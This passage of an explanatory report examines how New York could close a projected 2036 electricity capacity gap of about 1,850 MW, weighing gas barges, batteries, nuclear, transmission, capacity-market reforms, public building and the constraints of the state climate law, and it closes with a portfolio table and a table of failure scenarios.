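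An owner can also replace old turbines on the same site, which already has a grid connection and often a fuel supply. Even so, AlphaGen's proposed barges at Gowanus would not start operating before mid-2031.

The wait for turbines is part of the problem. By late 2025, GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had sold nearly all the large gas turbines it could make through 2028. A developer that orders one in 2027 would probably receive it in 2030 or later, then need a year or more to install and test it. A project with its permits ready could still be running by 2033, but one that has yet to find a site would probably miss that date.

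### Batteries, wind and solar

NYISO's current connection study covers about 90 projects with more than 15,600 MW of capacity, and none of them burns gas. Two-thirds of the capacity is storage, including 1,676 MW of stand-alone batteries in New York City. The study should finish by the end of 2026, about two years after applications closed. If later studies take as long, a developer that applies in 2028 would get its results in 2030 and could still open a battery well before 2036.

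Many of these projects will fail. Only seven generating projects, totaling 3,493 MW, have started construction since New York passed its climate law in 2019. Batteries also face local opposition, which grew after three fires at New York storage sites in the summer of 2023. But the state needs only a fraction of the proposed batteries to close the statewide gap.

A 100 MW battery that stores four hours of power could supply only about 27 MW if it had to last through New York City's 15-hour shortage.

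Wind and solar can help recharge batteries between shortages. Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* says land-based wind was generally strong during Winter Storm Fern, but its output varied so much that operators had to intervene. New offshore wind would be more useful to the city because it can connect there directly. However, Post Journal's *ISO calls for new generation, transmission upgrades* (2026) reported that federal actions have delayed projects already under construction. Investors therefore have little reason to expect a new offshore project by 2033.

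### Lines from outside the state and nuclear power

Connecting New York to another region can take more than a decade. The developers of the Champlain Hudson line applied for state permits in 2010, began construction in 2022 and finished in 2026, at a cost of about $6 billion. It would be harder to find power for a second line, because New York's neighbors are growing short themselves. Quebec has little to spare in winter, when New York will need more help by 2036.

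Governor Hochul released a nuclear power plan on 18 November 2026, the day NYISO announced the shortage. The Post-Journal reported that the plan is part of her effort to add 5,000 MW of nuclear capacity. If the new reactors were out of service 5% of the time, they would equal about 4,750 MW of perfect capacity, more than two and a half times the 2036 gap. They could also run in winter without gas.

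New nuclear reactors are very unlikely to be ready by 2036. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about ten years after construction began and roughly seven years late. Together they cost about $35 billion and can generate about 2,200 MW. New York would also need time to choose sites and designs and obtain federal licenses before construction could start. Smaller reactors may be quicker to build, but no US company has a commercial record with them. New reactors could more realistically replace old plants in the 2040s.

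The location of new power plants also matters. Hochul's first nuclear proposal, in 2025, was for a plant upstate. Popa and Burrell found that no amount of new supply in the westernmost zone could close the 2036 gap, so large upstate reactors might also need new lines to carry their power south.

### How the capacity market is meant to attract new plants

Power plants earn money by selling electricity, but a plant that runs only a few days a year can't cover its costs that way. The capacity market pays owners to keep their plants available. NYISO estimates the yearly cost of building and running a new peaking plant, which operates mainly when demand is high, and subtracts what the plant would earn from selling electricity and reserves. It uses the result, called the net cost of new entry, to set a demand curve, under which the capacity price rises when supply is tight and falls when there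 is a surplus.

Suppose a new plant costs $200 per kilowatt a year and would earn $50 from other sales, so it needs $150 from the capacity market. If NYISO sets the curve correctly, the price reaches about $150 when the state has just enough capacity, and developers build before a shortage starts. If NYISO underestimates the cost and sets the curve at $100, a developer would have to wait for a shortage severe enough to push the price to $150.

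The market monitor, Potomac Economics (2026), thinks NYISO has made this kind of mistake. Its review of the market found that, everywhere except New York City, the demand curve assumed a new plant would cost much less than it really does. Batteries without extra subsidies and new turbines that can burn both gas and oil would not earn enough to justify building them. Some existing plants did not earn enough to cover the cost of staying open, and owners had given notice that they would retire 1,200 MW. The monitor also blamed the mismatch between NYISO's planning studies and the capacity market, which NYISO had partly corrected for 2026–27.

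In March 2026 LeeVanSchaick said that a competitive market with low barriers to entry should attract new plants when a shortage is coming, but that New York was getting few. This weakens the monitor's own argument that people will respond to higher prices, which they can do only if prices rise in time and the state lets them build.

### The reforms the market monitor wants

LeeVanSchaick proposed four changes to attract supply:

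- let developers build new conventional plants, at least where reliability requires them;
- make clear that these plants can keep operating under future regulations;
- base the demand curve on the real cost of new supply, and pay old and new plants the same price for capacity;
- replace the deliverability test with more local prices.

The deliverability test checks whether the grid can carry a new plant's power to customers elsewhere in the region. A plant that fails may have to pay for grid upgrades before it can sell all its capacity. Potomac Economics' *MMU Comments on Deliverability* (2025) argues that a single pass-or-fail calculation can't capture what some resources contribute, because their value depends on chance. It favors dividing the state into more capacity zones, so that a plant behind a crowded line would receive a lower price but avoid a large upfront bill.

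This would suit batteries well, since they can help in some shortages even if the lines are full in others. It would also give developers a better reason to build near New York City. But prices in small zones can change sharply when one plant opens or closes, which makes them a risky basis for a 20-year loan.

A higher demand curve would be expensive, because every plant receives the capacity price. An extra $50 per kilowatt a year for 35,000 MW would cost $1.75 billion a year. If only 1,850 MW of new supply received it, the cost would be about $93 million. This is why some people want separate prices for old and new plants.

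The monitor and FTI Consulting both advised NYISO to reject separate prices, according to RTO Insider's *MMU, FTI Argue for Maintaining Uniform Pricing in NYISO Capacity Market*. Their position has some force in New York because a megawatt from a repaired turbine prevents a shortage as well as one from a new turbine, and if owners of old plants can't pay for repairs, the state will have to replace those plants sooner. But many existing plants would stay open at the lower price, so customers would spend much of the $1.75 billion on supply they would have had anyway.

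The monitor doesn't support higher prices in every case. It warned that adjusting the demand curve to match overly cautious planning would keep more capacity than the state needs, "at great cost to ratepayers", Utility Dive reported.

### State contracts and public building

NYISO's main argument for markets is that private developers bear the loss if a plant costs too much or turns out to be unnecessary. That protection is worth less if hardly anyone builds plants. Participants in New York's market have asked whether a market designed to attract new plants still has value when state contracts drive most new investment (Potomac Economics, 2025).

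State contracts give a developer a predictable income for many years, which makes borrowing easier. They have worked for projects the market would not have built, including the Champlain Hudson line and Empire Wind. But a contract doesn't guarantee that a project will be built, and developers canceled several offshore wind contracts with New York when costs rose in 2023 and 2024.

Existing contracts for wind and solar pay mainly for clean energy rather than for power during a shortage. If the state uses contracts to close the gap, it will have to pay for supply that is available when power is short.

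The New York Power Authority could also build plants itself. The 2023 law that requires it to close its small gas plants gave it wider powers to build renewable projects. As a public body, it can usually borrow at lower interest rates than a private company. For a battery that costs $1,500 per kilowatt, repayments over 20 years come to about $153 per kilowatt a year at 8% interest and $120 at 5%. The authority could start building before prices rise, which would help with projects that take a decade.

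If demand fell short of the forecast, the state would still have to repay the loans for public plants, so the public would bear the same risk that IPPNY, the power producers' trade group, warns about with utility-owned plants. New public plants would also push down the capacity price, which might cause some private plants to close. Public building therefore makes most sense for nuclear plants and other projects too slow or risky for private developers. For repairs and batteries, better prices could work within a few years, and customers would lose less if the forecast proved wrong.

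### The conflict with the climate law

New York's Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 set targets of 70% renewable electricity by 2030 and zero-emission electricity by 2040. Several of the quickest ways to fill the gap rely on plants that burn gas or oil. The Post Journal reported in July that NYISO expects the state to need such plants for at least another 20 years.

The law has already stopped some new plants. In October 2021, state regulators refused air permits for gas projects at Astoria, in Queens, and at Danskammer, partly because the projects were inconsistent with the law. Together they would have supplied nearly 1,000 MW, about half the 2036 gap.

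The 2040 target also deters investors from projects that regulators might approve. A plant that opens in 2032 would have only eight years to earn back its cost, unless its owner could convert it to a clean fuel. At 8% interest, a plant that costs $2,200 per kilowatt must earn about $224 per kilowatt a year to recover that cost over 20 years, but about $383, or 70% more, to recover it over eight.

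That conversion is uncertain. A coalition that includes IPPNY argued in a state proceeding that there won't be enough clean plants capable of running on demand by 2040. The new Gowanus barges could switch to hydrogen only if it were available and affordable in New York.

In late spring 2026, the Legislature voted to delay deadlines under the climate law, according to Post Journal's *State power grid operator calls for diverse investment* (2026). The delay gives the state more time to cut emissions, but it helps the owner of a new gas plant only if it lets the plant run longer. The Public Service Commission can also temporarily suspend or modify the law's electricity requirements if they threaten safe and adequate service, though lenders may hesitate to rely on a temporary exception.

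The conflict is smaller if gas plants run only in emergencies. If 1,850 MW of these plants ran for 100 hours a year, they would produce about 0.1% of the electricity New York is expected to use in 2036. In NYISO's *2025-2044 Outlook Explores Pathways to a Reliable, Cleaner Grid* (2026), scenarios with 90% or 95% zero-emission electricity needed much less investment than a fully zero-emission grid. The state could let some plants stay open after 2040 with strict limits on their hours. People living nearby would still have reason to object, because the plants would run on hot days, when the air is often already bad.

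### A portfolio that reaches 1,850 MW

The following combination would close the statewide gap in 2036 without nuclear power or a new line from another region.

| Measure | Actual size (MW) | Share that counts | Perfect capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Power Authority's small gas plants | 517 | 52% | 270 |
| Keep some of the old plants NYISO expects to lose | 500 | 75% | 375 |
| Build the new Gowanus barges, with firm fuel | 819 | 95% | 780 |
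| Add four-hour batteries beyond those in the base case | 300 | 85% | 255 |
| Cut new data centers' demand by 25% during shortages | 425 | 59% | 250 |
| Total | | | 1,930 |

The small gas plants count for 52% because the table assumes they have no firm fuel in winter and are out of service 5% of the time. The 75% for old plants is based on how often they have recently been out of service. The new barges would add their full value because NYISO's base case excludes the existing ones once their temporary extension ends.

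The total is 80 MW above the target and would just meet the 1,925 MW that NYISO would need if all the new supply were in New York City.

The same measures would not quite cover the city's own shortage. The small gas plants in the city would provide roughly 450 MW in summer, the new barges 780 MW and the old plants perhaps 225 MW. Over a 15-hour shortage, the batteries would average only 80 MW, even if all of them were in the city. Without the data center cuts, which would be mostly upstate, the total is about 1,535 MW, leaving the city about 315 MW short. Con Edison's 700 to 800 MW cable could cover the rest if it opened on time and upstate New York had power to send.

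The portfolio has little room for anything to go wrong, as the table shows.

| What goes wrong | Effect (MW) | Statewide shortfall left in 2036 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers don't cut their demand | 250 | 170 |
| The small gas plants close | 270 | 190 |
| The new barges have no firm winter fuel | 350 | 270 |
| The old plants fail | 375 | 295 |
| Companies build 1,100 MW of large loads that NYISO left out | 650 | 570 |
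| The new barges never open | 780 | 700 |

Some of these failures could happen together. If the state decides to enforce the climate law strictly, it could close the small gas plants and block the new barges, which together provide more than half of the total. A gas shortage during a long cold spell could also affect both. The portfolio also depends on the 6,200 MW of solar, wind and storage already in the base case, and every project that fails to open would add to the gap.

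More batteries are the most practical backup if the barge project fails. Replacing the barges' contribution to the statewide total would take about 820 MW of additional four-hour batteries, or somewhat more as the batteries' value declines. Developers could wait until about 2030 to apply for connection, and by then the state should know whether AlphaGen has its permits and financing. Batteries would do much less for New York City, so if the barge project fails, the city will need another large source of local power or a new transmission line with enough supply to feed it.
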